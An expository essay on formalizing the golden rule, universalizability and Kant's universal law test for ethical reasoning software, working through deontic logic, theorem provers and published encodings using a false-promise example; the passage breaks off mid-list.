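# Encoding the golden rule and universalizability in logic for ethical reasoning software

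## What is a role-reversal test, and what does a machine need to run one?

A role-reversal test judges an action by changing who does it or who undergoes it. The best known is the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* pairs it with a negative "silver rule" against doing to others what you would not have done to you. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), proposed a more demanding test, that you act only on a principle you can at the same time will everyone to act on. Philosophers have long argued over both, and since at least the 1970s a few logicians and computer scientists have tried to write such tests down precisely enough for a machine to apply them.

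Formalizing role-reversal tests is part of machine ethics, the field that tries to build software that can reason about obligation and prohibition. Many systems in the field start from a list of rules such as "do not harm" or "help others". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that these lists cover actions but ignore purposes, and that somebody has to foresee the exceptions. For example, a rule against causing harm forbids a surgeon from cutting a willing patient unless a programmer adds an exception for surgery. Role-reversal tests look attractive by comparison because they name no particular action, so the same test might give a verdict on any action a user enters. However, somebody still has to choose the words that describe the action, and the test can only reverse or generalize those words.

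### One promise, three operations

In Olson's main example, Karli wants to travel but lacks the money, so she considers borrowing it from her friend Jan on a promise of repayment that she does not intend to keep. Her motive is less sympathetic than that of the man in Kant's original example, who is in financial distress and knows he will never be able to repay.

Kant tests an agent's maxim rather than her behaviour alone. A maxim is a principle of action that states what she will do, for what purpose and, in some versions, in what circumstances. Karli's maxim is "I will make Jan a false promise of repayment in order to get money to travel." A maxim must include the purpose. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, treats Kant's formula as a test of whether a person's reasons are sufficient, and a maxim without a purpose contains no reason to test.

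Authors disagree about whether a maxim should include circumstances. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill and writes a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Olson leaves out C to guard against tailoring, which is adding detail to a maxim so that it passes a test it should fail. Singh's version is closer to Kant's text on this point, because the borrower's maxim in Kant's example starts with a condition, "If I believe myself to be in pecuniary distress".

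There are three different things one can do with Karli's plan, and people often run them together.

One is to exchange the two persons. Karli lying to Jan becomes Jan lying to Karli:

FalsePromise(karli, jan) becomes FalsePromise(jan, karli)

To apply the golden rule, Karli imagines herself as the lender and asks whether she is willing to be cheated in the same situation. If she is unwilling but cheats Jan anyway, she lacks golden-rule consistency. The words "in the same situation" matter, and Harry Gensler includes them in his version of the rule in "The Golden Rule", a chapter of his book *Formal Ethics*: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The test involves only two people, and its outcome depends on what Karli is willing to accept, so she passes if she honestly would not mind being cheated.

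Another operation is to replace the names by variables, so that like cases get like judgements:

If Karli may lie to Jan, then for every x and y placed as Karli and Jan are, x may lie to y.

This is universalizability, the requirement that a judgement or maxim hold for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. It stops Karli from claiming that she may lie just because she is Karli. But universalizability alone requires only that she judge similar cases alike, so it does not rule out the lie. She can satisfy it by granting that anyone short of travel money may cheat a friend, and that Jan may cheat her in the same situation.

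The universal law test goes further and supposes that everyone actually does it:

For every x who wants money to travel, there is some y to whom x makes a false promise.

That sentence describes what people do, not what they may do. It describes the universalized world, an imagined one in which everyone with the same purpose or circumstances acts on the maxim. Karli must then ask whether she can will her own maxim and that world together. Kant thinks a borrower in her position cannot, because nobody in such a world would believe a promise of this sort, and lenders would laugh at it. Olson warns against the common mistake of reading "can will" as "would like". The test does not depend on whether Karli would mind being lied to.

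Universalizability is easy to confuse with the universal law test because replacing names with variables is one step of that test, since nobody can suppose that "everyone" acts on a maxim that still mentions Jan. Writers also often use "universalizability" for Kant's whole test. Reinikainen (2005), in *The Golden Rule and the Requirement of Universalizability*, uses the word when he traces doubts about the golden rule to Kant, who ranked the rule below his own requirement.

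Kant gives his reasons for that ranking in a footnote. He calls the golden rule trivial and says it gives no basis for duties to oneself. It also gives no basis for helping others, because many people would happily go without help if that excused them from giving any. And a criminal could use it against the judge, who would not want to be sentenced either. This last objection shows how much exchanging the persons differs from replacing their names with variables. A judge who imagines trading places with the criminal is unwilling to be sentenced, but he can easily agree that any judge may sentence any convict, himself included. A more careful statement of the golden rule might avoid Kant's objections, and Gensler's clause about the same situation is one attempt at it.

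### What "contradiction" can mean

Kant says that Karli's maxim would contradict itself if made universal, but it is not obvious what would contradict what. Korsgaard sorts the interpretations into three kinds, and the choice among them affects which maxims a program will reject.

On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable. If everyone who needed money made false promises of repayment, lenders would stop accepting them and the practice would die out. Karli would then have to imagine herself making a kind of promise that no longer exists.

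The teleological reading appeals to natural purposes. For example, promising serves to create trust, and it could no longer do that if everyone made false promises.

On the practical reading, Karli's maxim involves a practical contradiction, which means that her action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone acted on the maxim. Her lie gets her the money because Jan believes it, and Jan believes it because most people keep such promises. If everyone lied for money, lying would no longer be a way to get it, yet Karli still proposes to get money by lying.

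All three readings rule out the false promise, and for nearly the same reason, but they differ on killing. Korsgaard discusses the philosopher Paul Dietrichson's example of a woman who resolves to kill any baby of hers weighing less than six pounds. Since that maxim gives no reason for the killing, Korsgaard changes it to one in which a mother kills children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. We can conceive of every mother doing this without contradiction. Promising depends on a convention that people can destroy by abusing it, but killing depends only on the laws of nature and stays possible however many people do it. The logical reading therefore doesn't rule out the mother's maxim, which is plainly the wrong result.

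Dietrichson's remedy was to class the maxim of killing a child among those that people can conceive as universal but cannot will. Korsgaard rejects this because Kant, in the *Groundwork*, links that kind of failure to wide duties, which leave a person some latitude in how and how far to fulfil them, while the duty not to kill a child leaves none.

Natural purposes can be assigned to instincts, such as the instinct for self-preservation, but the agent need not care about those purposes. Someone intent on suicide has no plans that require the instinct for self-preservation to work well, so its malfunction contradicts nothing he wills. Korsgaard finds the same weakness in the argument of H. J. Paton, the reading's main defender, who could condemn the false promise only by assuming that human purposes can't be in harmony without promises and the trust they create.

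The practical reading does better with violence, but the result depends on how the killer's purpose is described. In an example Korsgaard herself calls silly, a job candidate thinks of murdering the rival ahead of her. If murder were the standard way to get jobs, she would be the next victim and could not keep the job. This works only if her purpose is to hold the job securely. If her purpose is described as getting the rival dead, universal murder would not defeat it. For the same reason, the practical reading has great difficulty with killing for revenge or out of hatred, where the killer wants only the immediate result. Korsgaard admits this, and admits that suicide is a difficult case too. She thinks Kant's humanity principle, which forbids treating a person merely as a means, handles the revenge cases easily.

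Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than the practical reading. Kant's sentence about the false promise supports both, since he writes that universal lying would make impossible "the promise and the end one might have in making it". The logical reading needs the promise to be impossible, and the practical reading needs the end to be. Korsgaard grants that Kant uses language that fits all three readings, and she rests her case for the practical one mainly on philosophical grounds. Singh and Olson both build on the practical reading, largely because it can deal with violence, but they also inherit its failure to deal with revenge.

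Kant also distinguishes two ways a maxim can fail. Some maxims fail because nobody can even conceive of them as universal laws. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception, and Kant connects it with strict duties. Others are conceivable as universal laws, but nobody can will them as such. This is a contradiction in the will, and it goes with wide duties. Karli's false promise fails in the first way. Another maxim from Olson, to always refuse to help others so that one has time for leisure, fails in the second. A world without help is conceivable, and Kant even remarks that the human race could get by in it, but a person who willed that world would be willing away help that she will sooner or later need.

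On the practical reading, both failures consist in a thwarted purpose. In a contradiction in conception, that purpose is written into the maxim, while in a contradiction in the will it is one that any agent must have in order to will anything. Korsgaard suggests the will's general effectiveness and its freedom to take up new ends as candidates for such essential purposes, and leaves the full list open. Olson uses staying alive. Because an essential purpose isn't supplied by the maxim, a programmer needs an additional premise that somebody has to write down and defend.

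### The logic and the software

"Karli" and "Jan" name particular individuals, while variables can stand for anyone. Quantifiers indicate how many individuals a statement applies to. ∀x means "for every x", and ∃y means "there is at least one y". Changing the order of the quantifiers can change what the statement means.

∀x ∃y Lies(x, y)

means that everyone lies to somebody. Swap the quantifiers, ∃y ∀x Lies(x, y), and there is one unlucky person to whom everyone lies. The universalized world needs the first version, since no sensible test would send the whole of humanity to borrow from Jan.

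Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The basic one is

Op

for "it ought to be that p". The others come from it: p is forbidden when O¬p holds and permitted when O¬p does not. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe the standard system, which also has an axiom that p and not-p are never both obligatory.

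This system handles duties that arise from a violation badly. Suppose Karli ought to repay, and that if she does not repay she ought at least to tell Jan. One might write the second duty as O(¬repay → tell). But once O(repay) is in place, standard deontic logic yields O(¬repay → q) for any q whatever, including that Karli should burn Jan's house down. Dyadic deontic logic avoids this by stating an obligation relative to a circumstance:

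O{A|B}

which reads "A is obligatory, given B". The duty to tell Jan becomes O{tell | ¬repay}, and it no longer comes free with everything else.

Logicians give such formulas a meaning through possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, ranked from better to worse. In Lennart Åqvist's system E, the version that Benzmüller and colleagues use as their sample, O{A|B} is true when A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. Suppose Karli leaves Jan alone in world w1, promises and repays in w2, and promises and keeps the money in w3. Worlds w1 and w2 rank equally, and both rank above w3. The best world containing a promise is w2, and Karli repays in it, so O{repay | promise} is true. The unconditional O(repay) is false because w1 is also among the best worlds, and she has nothing to repay in it.

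Working this out is model checking, which means computing whether a formula is true in a given, fully specified model. Logicians write the result as

M ⊨ O{repay | promise}

where M is the model. With a finite model a computer can always finish the job. But somebody had to supply the model, and here that included the ranking that puts the broken promise at the bottom.

A theorem prover does not need one fixed model. It is software that searches for or checks a proof from stated premises, and

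Γ ⊢ φ

means that φ follows from the set of premises Γ. Such a conclusion holds in every model of the premises. The companion tool looks for a countermodel, a model in which the premises are true and φ is false. Does "Karli has promised" on its own yield O{repay | promise}? It does not, and the three worlds provide the countermodel: rank w3 level with w2, and the obligation disappears while the promise stands.

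Isabelle/HOL is an interactive prover for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as individuals. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a problem to automatic provers, and its Nitpick tool searches for countermodels. Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every formula in it, so sometimes neither tool finds anything and the question stays open. Benzmüller and colleagues say this was often not a problem in their case studies.

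Researchers embed a deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL by treating each deontic formula as a function that gives true or false at each possible world, and by defining each operator by its truth condition in higher-order logic. Existing provers and model finders can then work on deontic formulas directly, so nobody has to build a new prover for each logic.

Ordinary proof has a property that fits badly with everyday reasoning: adding premises never removes a conclusion. Jan believes Karli's promise because people usually mean what they promise. If she then hears that Karli has already cheated two other friends, she stops believing it. Nonmonotonic logic permits this kind of retreat, in which a new fact withdraws an earlier conclusion. Olson's system has a default rule of the sort:

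Γ ⊬ Perm(M) ⇒ Γ ⊢ ¬Perm(M)

If the premises do not prove that maxim M is permissible, the system concludes that M is impermissible. It withdraws that conclusion if an added fact completes the proof. Treating a maxim as impermissible until it is proven permissible is an ethical choice as well as a logical one.

### Four inputs

To run any of these tests on Karli, a program needs four things.

To run the test, a machine needs a description of the act to use as input. In this example, the act is falsely promising Jan repayment to get travel money.

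The machine needs a rule for reversing or universalizing the description. For the golden rule, it can simply swap the names. For the universal law test, the rule must specify what replaces each name. In Olson's version, "Karli" becomes "every agent who wants money to travel" and "Jan" becomes "some agent".

The program needs background facts, which are non-moral premises about how the world works. Olson supplies three for this case: somebody besides Karli wants travel money, a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only where others do not break theirs. Without the third, the program cannot derive that universal lying ruins Karli's plan, so it finds no contradiction and her plan passes the test.

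The machine also needs a criterion for its verdict. For the golden rule, the criterion is that Karli is unwilling to accept the act with the roles reversed, while Kant's test looks for a contradiction, in whichever sense the designer has chosen.

The other three inputs all depend on the description. If Karli's plan is entered as "asking a friend for money", the description is accurate but omits the lie, and the plan would pass the test because everyone could ask friends for money without putting an end to lending. Singh and Olson both start from a maxim that a person has already put into words, and both list this as a limitation of their systems.

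## Can the golden rule be stated so that software can check it?

The golden rule in its familiar wording, "treat others as you want to be treated", gives absurd results when someone applies it word for word. A patient with appendicitis wants the surgeon to cut him open and take out his appendix. If he has to treat the surgeon as he wants her to treat him, he has to cut her open and take out hers. A programmer who followed the wording would write something like this:

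If u wants x to do A to u, then u ought to do A to x.

That line omits the facts that the patient is ill, the surgeon is healthy, and only the surgeon knows how to operate.

Differences in taste also cause trouble. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* repeats a case from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which your elderly mother asks how your brother is, and you know that he has died in an accident. If you always want the truth, however bad, the literal rule requires you to tell her, even if she would much rather not know. Philosophy Now's *The Not So Golden Rule*, which is hostile to the rule, reports that Harry Gensler, the rule's best-known defender, concedes that it ignores differences in people's circumstances, relations, beliefs and attitudes.

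### A ban on a combination

Gensler, an American Jesuit and logician, keeps the rule but turns it into a prohibition. In the version that jorndoe (2022), in *Gensler's Golden Rule*, copied out for a philosophy forum, you must not combine two things:

- You do A to someone else.
- You are unwilling for anyone to do A to you in the same situation.

The patient no longer has to operate on anybody. He isn't doing anything to the surgeon, so one of the two parts of the forbidden combination is missing. The surgeon also complies with the rule. She is cutting someone, but she is willing for a colleague to cut her if she ever has appendicitis and asks for the operation. Without the words "in the same situation", the rule would forbid her to operate unless she were willing to have surgery today, while healthy.

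Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, gives a chapter to a formalized ethical theory that ends in a symbolic proof of the rule. In notation close to his, minus the underlining that he uses for imperatives, the ban is:

¬(Aux ∧ ¬u:∃F(F*Aux ∧ ■(FAxu → MAxu)))

Aux stands for you (u) doing A to x, and "u:" for your accepting whatever follows the colon. F*Aux means that F is a complete description of your act in general terms that name nobody. The box ■ means "in every case, real or imagined", and M means "may". The whole line means "don't do A to x unless you accept that x may do A to you in any case that fits the complete description of your act with the roles swapped".

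A ban on a combination is weaker than it looks. Take Karli's plan to cheat Jan with a false promise. In deontic notation, Gensler's rule for her has the form

O¬(cheat ∧ unwilling)

and not

unwilling → O¬cheat.

Suppose Karli is unwilling for anyone to cheat her. It doesn't follow from this and the ban that she ought not to cheat Jan. She ought not to cheat Jan while remaining unwilling to be cheated herself, and she could comply by giving up either the cheating or the unwillingness.

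It also matters that the person consents now and imagines only the situation. The Catholic Register quotes Gensler's question, which starts "Am I now willing that if I were in the same situation". With S for "I am in the same situation" and M for "you may do this to me", the question is about u:(S → M), not S → u:M. This answers Kant's objection about the criminal and the judge, because the judge is willing now that someone sentence him if he ever commits the crime. It also makes the rule easier to program, because a user can report what she accepts today but can only guess what she would accept as somebody else.

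The imagined situation has to be detailed, though. In the essay *The Golden Rule*, Michael McCullough, who is sympathetic to Gensler but not fully persuaded, takes "the same circumstances" to include the other person's beliefs and desires. In Sandel's case, you would have to imagine being an old woman who prefers not to know the news, and then decide whether you now accept that, if you were in her place, someone should tell you.

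### From acting to consenting

Gensler, in *Formal Ethics*, models his principles on those of logic, with Kant and the British philosopher R. M. Hare as his inspiration. He derives the golden rule from two simpler demands, conscientiousness and impartiality. Conscientiousness means keeping what you do and what you will in line with your moral beliefs. Impartiality means making the same moral judgement about similar acts, whoever the people involved are. For Karli, the derivation runs:

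1. Karli cheats Jan.
2. So, if she is conscientious, she believes that it is all right for her to cheat Jan.
3. So, if she is impartial, she believes that it would be all right for Jan to cheat her in the same situation.
4. So, if she is conscientious, she consents to Jan's cheating her in the same situation.

If Karli cheats Jan and does not consent to being cheated in the reversed case, she has failed to be conscientious, impartial, or both. Each step in this argument depends on an axiom that someone could reject.

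The step from line 1 to line 2 requires the axiom that people must not act unless they think the act is all right. This axiom is a norm, so it can hold even though people often do what they believe is wrong. A better objection is that some people have no moral belief about what they are doing. If Karli cheats without ever having asked herself whether cheating is wrong, her act doesn't conflict with any belief of hers, and it seems harsh to call her inconsistent. A milder axiom would forbid only doing what one thinks is wrong, but line 2 wouldn't follow from it, because not thinking an act wrong is different from thinking it all right.

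Going from 2 to 3 requires universalizability. The logician Moshe Kroy built a formula for Kant's test on much the same move, from a permission for one agent to a permission for all. Anyone who rejects universalizability must hold that it matters who a person is, beyond everything that is true of her in general terms. Loyalty to one's family is not enough, because "A mother may favour her own child" names nobody and holds for every mother. An egoist who thinks that everybody, Jan included, ought to serve Karli's interests does reject the axiom. Hare would reply that she is misusing the word "ought", because he took universalizability to be a thesis of logic rather than morals. I doubt this would persuade the egoist, who can say that she understands the word but disagrees about whose interests count.

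The step from 3 to 4 assumes that anyone who thinks an act is all right also consents to it. Thomas Hobbes gives a reason to doubt this, since he held that a man may resist his executioner even if the sentence is just. A man who thinks his execution is all right but refuses to consent to it doesn't obviously contradict himself. Gensler's axiom is safest if "consent" means very little, perhaps only that one makes no moral complaint. But then Karli can satisfy the conclusion while hating the thought of losing her savings, as long as she wouldn't accuse Jan of anything.

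To run the test, Karli imagines that Jan is the one short of travel money, that she herself has the savings, and that she trusts Jan as Jan now trusts her. She then tells a program whether she is going to make the false promise and whether she consents to Jan's making it in the imagined case. If she answers yes to the first and no to the second, the program reports a violation. The check takes a single line of code, but its result is reliable only if Karli is honest about her own attitudes, and she may not be, since she is planning to lie.

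### The fanatic

Hare saw that a person who is committed enough can pass this kind of test. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he discusses a Nazi who wants to exterminate Jews and sincerely accepts that others should kill him too if he turned out to be Jewish. The man acts on what he believes, judges the reversed case in the same way, and consents to it. He satisfies every step of Gensler's derivation, so the program detects no inconsistency.

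Hare thought that such people are rare, and that most who talk like this have not really imagined the victim's position. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he went further and argued that anyone who fully grasps another person's suffering acquires an equally strong wish not to suffer like that in the other's place. A true fanatic would then have to want his ideal more than all of his victims together want to live. Gensler also asks people to learn how their act affects others, and to imagine those effects vividly, before testing themselves for consistency. None of this helps a program that receives only the answer "yes, I consent", because it cannot tell a well-informed yes from a thoughtless one.

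Gensler does not claim that the rule can do more. In an essay reposted on the GCGI website, he writes that it "only prescribes consistency" and is no infallible guide to right and wrong. *Ethics and the Golden Rule* also argues against reducing all of morality to it. By checking for a violation, Karli can learn only whether her act and her attitudes are consistent, which the Nazi's also are.

One could try to exclude the fanatic by taking desires out of the rule. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* defends the rule as a principle of fairness that doesn't depend on what agents and recipients want, so that nobody can use it to impose their own preferences on others. A programmer must then find a standard of fair treatment other than what Karli would consent to.

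### Is the rule true by definition?

If breaking the golden rule is only a kind of inconsistency, the rule may follow from the meaning of the word "ought". *Universal Prescriptivism Revised* (Hoche, 1995) argues that two very general versions of the rule do. The first is "If I disapprove of someone's behaviour, I morally ought not to behave like this", and the second replaces "I morally ought" with "everybody morally ought".

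Hoche's argument starts from a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. "My wife deceives me, but I don't believe that she does" could be true of somebody, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Hoche concludes that asserting the first half commits the speaker to believing it, even though it doesn't entail that belief. He finds the same oddity in "You ought to do it, but I don't want you to", provided that "ought" expresses the speaker's own moral conviction and not, say, public opinion or good advice. So a sincere "ought" comes with a wish that the person do it.

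Hoche then proposes a conjunction as the simplest formula that could capture this. "Karli ought to repay Jan" means that I want everyone to do what they have promised when certain conditions hold, and that those conditions hold for Karli and Jan. In his example, the conditions are that the promiser can keep the promise, that keeping it is in the promisee's true interest, and that nobody's contrary interest outweighs the promisee's.

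Hoche recommends the prophet Nathan's method for finding out whether you really want something of everyone. Nathan told King David about a rich man who robbed a poor one, without naming either. David was furious, which revealed a principle that his own adultery with Bathsheba had violated. The method is an alternative to Gensler's exercise in imagination, because David judges the case before he knows it is about him and so never has to picture himself as the victim.

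Hoche goes on to a proof in ordinary first-order logic, and the golden rule comes out on a line with no premises, which makes it a logical truth. The reason is easier to see in shorter notation. Let W be "I want everyone to act like this under condition C". On Hoche's analysis, "you ought to act like this" is W ∧ C. The golden rule, "if I hold this principle, then anyone in condition C ought to act on it", becomes

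W → (C → (W ∧ C))

which is true whatever W and C are. The proof is correct, but the rule has become trivial because "ought" already contains the speaker's wish. Hoche accepts the consequence that obligation is never objective and that everyone's "ought" rests on what they themselves will. The Nazi's "ought" is then in perfect order too.

Anyone who thinks that Karli ought to repay Jan regardless of what the speaker wants will reject the analysis, and the proof along with it. Hoche himself says that readers who don't agree that the sentence sounds odd would do well to stop following his argument. His versions also don't involve exchanging roles, so even if he is right about them, Gensler's rule could still be false.

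### What runs on a computer

Gensler also wrote LogiCola, a program that teaches logic but does not apply the golden rule to anyone's plans. It generates random exercises to go with his textbook, marks the answers, and records the student's progress. Its "Training Wheels" option gives hints for proofs, such as highlighting two earlier lines that the student may be able to combine. A student who works through the book can learn to follow the golden-rule proof, but a user like Karli would still have to do the imagining and judging herself.

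Cornelius Diekmann, who says he taught himself philosophy, came closer to a machine test. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, builds a small moral world inside the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. His example population consists of Alice, Bob, Carol and Eve. An action is a pair of worlds, one before and one after. An intention is a function that takes a person and a world and returns a new world, or else fails:

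person ⇒ world ⇒ new world, or failure

Diekmann also has what he calls a maxim, which is not a principle of action in Kant's sense but a standard of judgement. It takes a person and an action and returns true if the action is good from that person's point of view:

person ⇒ action ⇒ true or false

The program tests an intention against the golden rule by working out what would happen if everyone acted on it. It puts each person in the agent's place in turn and collects the resulting actions. It can then judge each action from each person's point of view, since stealing looks different to the thief and the victim. Four agents and four viewpoints make sixteen checks, and because the number of checks is finite, the program always finishes.

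Swapping only the names of two people can give the wrong result. Suppose Jan has 100 euros and Karli has none, the intention is to trick the other person out of 50, and the standard is that I don't get poorer. When Karli is the agent, Jan loses 50, so the action is bad from Jan's point of view. When Jan is the agent, the trick fails because Karli has nothing to take. In Diekmann's model a failed intention leaves the world as it was, so Karli has no complaint. A program that checked only the reversed case from Karli's side, as Gensler's rule suggests, would therefore let her trick Jan. To get "the same situation", the programmer must swap the bank balances as well as the names.

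Other results depend on what the programmer includes in the model of the world. If it contains only balances, then Jan giving Karli 50 euros and Karli cheating Jan out of 50 euros are the same action, because the balances before and after are the same. Diekmann knows that judging by outcomes puts him at odds with Kant, and he calls his document an unstable snapshot of sensible and less sensible experiments. He also defines a standard named "anything is fine with me", which returns true for every person and every action, so any intention passes, much as Hare's fanatic does.

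Gensler's formula is harder to automate than Diekmann's sixteen checks because its ∃F ranges over all properties. Programs usually represent a property as the set of things that have it. With four people, there are 2⁴ = 16 such sets and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations between two people. With twenty people, there are over a million sets and 2⁴⁰⁰ relations, too many for any machine to go through one by one. If the domain is infinite, a program has to search for proofs instead, and in higher-order logic that search may never end.

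The program also cannot distinguish being a particular person from having a property that only that person has, and a faster machine would not fix this. One of the sixteen sets contains only Karli. If she is the only one who needs travel money, "being Karli" and "needing travel money" are the same set, but universalizability depends on the difference between them. Karli could grant that anyone who has the property of being Karli may cheat Jan, and she would satisfy the formula without conceding anything. Gensler excludes such properties by requiring descriptions that name nobody, but the program cannot apply this rule to sets, which do not record how a property was described.

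A finite list of properties avoids both problems. The programmer writes, for example, ten yes-or-no questions that mention no names, such as whether the borrower needs money and whether the lender trusts her. Two situations count as the same if all ten answers match, which a computer can check instantly. But by choosing the questions, the programmer has decided which properties determine whether two situations are the same.

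### Gewirth's agent in a theorem prover

Gensler's derivation applies only to people who have moral beliefs. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to start only from the fact that a person acts for a purpose. His Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being and grant the same right to all other agents, or contradict herself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, partly because others had proposed the principle as a way to limit the dangers of artificial general intelligence.

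They follow Deryck Beyleveld's summary of the argument, which has these steps. I act for a purpose. I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. Therefore I have a claim right to them, meaning a right that puts others under a duty. Therefore every agent has a claim right to them.

The argument turns on the word "I", which ordinary deontic logic cannot express. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add contexts, an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan. Each context has an agent and a world, and "I" refers to the agent of the context. A sentence is a priori if it is true in every context, as "I am here now" is on Kaplan's account. They define a right as follows:

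a has a right to P = it is obligatory that nobody interferes with a's having P

The proof also needs premises, and Gewirth did not supply all of them.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Whoever acts on a purpose regards it as good. | Gewirth |
| Whoever regards a purpose as good also regards as good whatever she needs for it. | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Gewirth |
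| Everyone can have freedom and well-being, and everyone can lack them. | Added, because in this logic nothing necessary or impossible is obligatory |
| An agent is essentially an agent, from every point of view. | Added to make the argument valid |
| Anything possible is obligatory, given that it is a priori good for someone. | Added to make the argument valid |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. | Added, though close to Gewirth's own words |
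| Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not a real possibility. | An account of interference by Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |

To get from "I" to everyone, the proof starts in an arbitrary context C and shows that, seen from C, the agent of C has the right if she is an agent. Nothing in the proof depends on which context C is, so the result holds for all contexts, just as a proof about an arbitrary triangle holds for every triangle. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller stress that, as Gewirth had insisted, this step requires only logic and no moral principle of universality.

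Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's 2018 proof shows that, from her own standpoint, Karli has a right to her freedom and that, from her own standpoint, Jan has a right to hers. It does not follow that Karli must recognize Jan's right, which the principle is meant to establish. In the 2026 version of their encoding, they call this result the weak variant and add a strong one, in which every agent has the right from every standpoint. They then derive that an agent Y accepts agent X's claim and that everyone is obliged not to interfere with X.

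Isabelle accepted both proofs, so both theorems follow from the premises. The model finder Nitpick also found a model in which all the premises are true, which shows that they are consistent. The model has two possible worlds and one individual.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, report that automated provers helped reveal hidden issues in Gewirth's argument. The added premises are the clearest gain, because a critic can now challenge them one at a time. For example, the premise about interference looks vulnerable because it implies that if a flood makes it impossible for Karli to enjoy any well-being, some individual is interfering with her.

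Critics of Gewirth have long objected that even if Karli must pursue her own freedom for the sake of her purposes, this "ought" is addressed to her and gives Jan no reason to do anything. The encoding uses a single operator, O, for both Karli's obligation and Jan's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller introduce an obligation as something Karli ought to pursue, and a line later they treat it as directed at others. Because O doesn't specify who is under the obligation, the move from Karli's obligation to Jan's never appears as a separate step that a prover could reject.

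The premise that anything possible is obligatory, given that it is a priori good for someone, has a worse problem. In the logic they use, an obligation O{A|B} can hold only if A and B are possible together, which they verify as a lemma. The premise therefore requires that, for anything possible, it is also possible that it is a priori good for any given person, such as Karli. But whether something is a priori good for a person does not vary from world to world, so if it is possibly good for Karli, it is good for Karli. The premise therefore implies that everything possible is good for everyone, and so that being robbed is good for Karli.

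The proof therefore doesn't depend on Karli's agency. Her freedom is possible, so it is good, so it is obligatory, and she has the right whether or not she ever acts for a purpose. The theorem is true of agents in this system because it is true of every individual, including those who are not agents. The published 2018 proof begins by assuming "I act voluntarily on purpose E", but none of the later steps that establish the right use that assumption.

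The fault could probably be repaired by replacing the premise with a plain conditional: if something is a priori good for someone, and it could either happen or fail to happen, then it ought to happen. The proof would then use the premise that agents are essentially agents to show that freedom is good for Karli in every context, and her right would depend on her being an agent, as Gewirth intended. Isabelle could not have detected the fault, because the original proof contains no logical error.

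## Is Kant's test a simple consistency check?

Kant's test requires more than checking a maxim for consistency. If a programmer enters only Karli's maxim, with her name replaced by "everyone", a theorem prover finds no contradiction, so the check doesn't rule out her plan. The test looks easier to mechanize than Gewirth's argument because it depends on finding a contradiction, which is what theorem provers do.

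### Kroy's formula

In 1976 Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of the categorical imperative, which is Kant's name for his supreme principle of morality. Kroy worked in a deontic logic devised by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Hintikka gives every possible world a set of "deontically perfect" alternatives, which are worlds where people do everything they ought to do. An act is permitted if it happens in at least one of these perfect worlds, and obligatory if it happens in all of them. With P for "it is permitted that", Kroy's universalization step has the form

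P A(karli) → ∀x P A(x)

If Karli may do A, then everyone may do A.

This is only the requirement of universalizability. It makes Kroy's approach closer to the golden rule than to Kant's test, since Gensler's impartiality axiom allows nearly the same inference.

The universal law test is about a world in which everyone acts on the maxim together, so it would need something more like

P ∀x A(x)

Kroy's formula can be true when the other formula is false. Suppose Karli and Jan are the only lifeguards at a pool, and either may go to lunch at noon as long as the other stays. There is a perfect world where Karli is at lunch and another where Jan is, so each of them may go, and Kroy's formula is true. But there is no perfect world where both are at lunch, so they may not both go at once.

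Neither formula determines whether Karli may lie. Kroy's formula holds if everyone may lie and also if nobody may, so a program can't use it to reach a conclusion without first being given the acts that are permitted for somebody, which Kant's test was supposed to identify.

### Mere consistency

Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, tried to work out what a computer would need to apply Kant's test. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. The natural way to do this is to forbid an act if its universalized maxim is contradictory, permit it if not, and require it if the universalized maxim of not doing it is contradictory.

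In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Powers distinguishes three views of how the categorical imperative works, which he calls mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning, and coherency. He was sketching a research programme more than building a system. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) points out that he gave neither a detailed formalization nor a program, and concludes that formalizing Kant's first formula remained an open problem. Karli's case shows some of the details that a formalization would need.

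On the view Powers calls mere consistency, the machine stores maxims as rules and deduces actions from facts. Karli's universalized maxim becomes

∀x (WantsTravelMoney(x) → ∃y FalsePromise(x, y))

A model finder can show almost instantly that this formula is consistent. The formula is true in a world with two people where only Karli wants travel money and she makes Jan a false promise. It is also true in a world where nobody wants travel money, because a rule about everyone who wants it then applies to no one.

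To get Kant's contradiction, a programmer has to write more lines:

1. Everyone who wants travel money makes someone a false promise to repay.
2. If that is so, nobody believes a promise to repay from a person who wants travel money.
3. Karli wants travel money.
4. Karli gets money from Jan only if Jan believes her promise.
5. Karli gets money from Jan.

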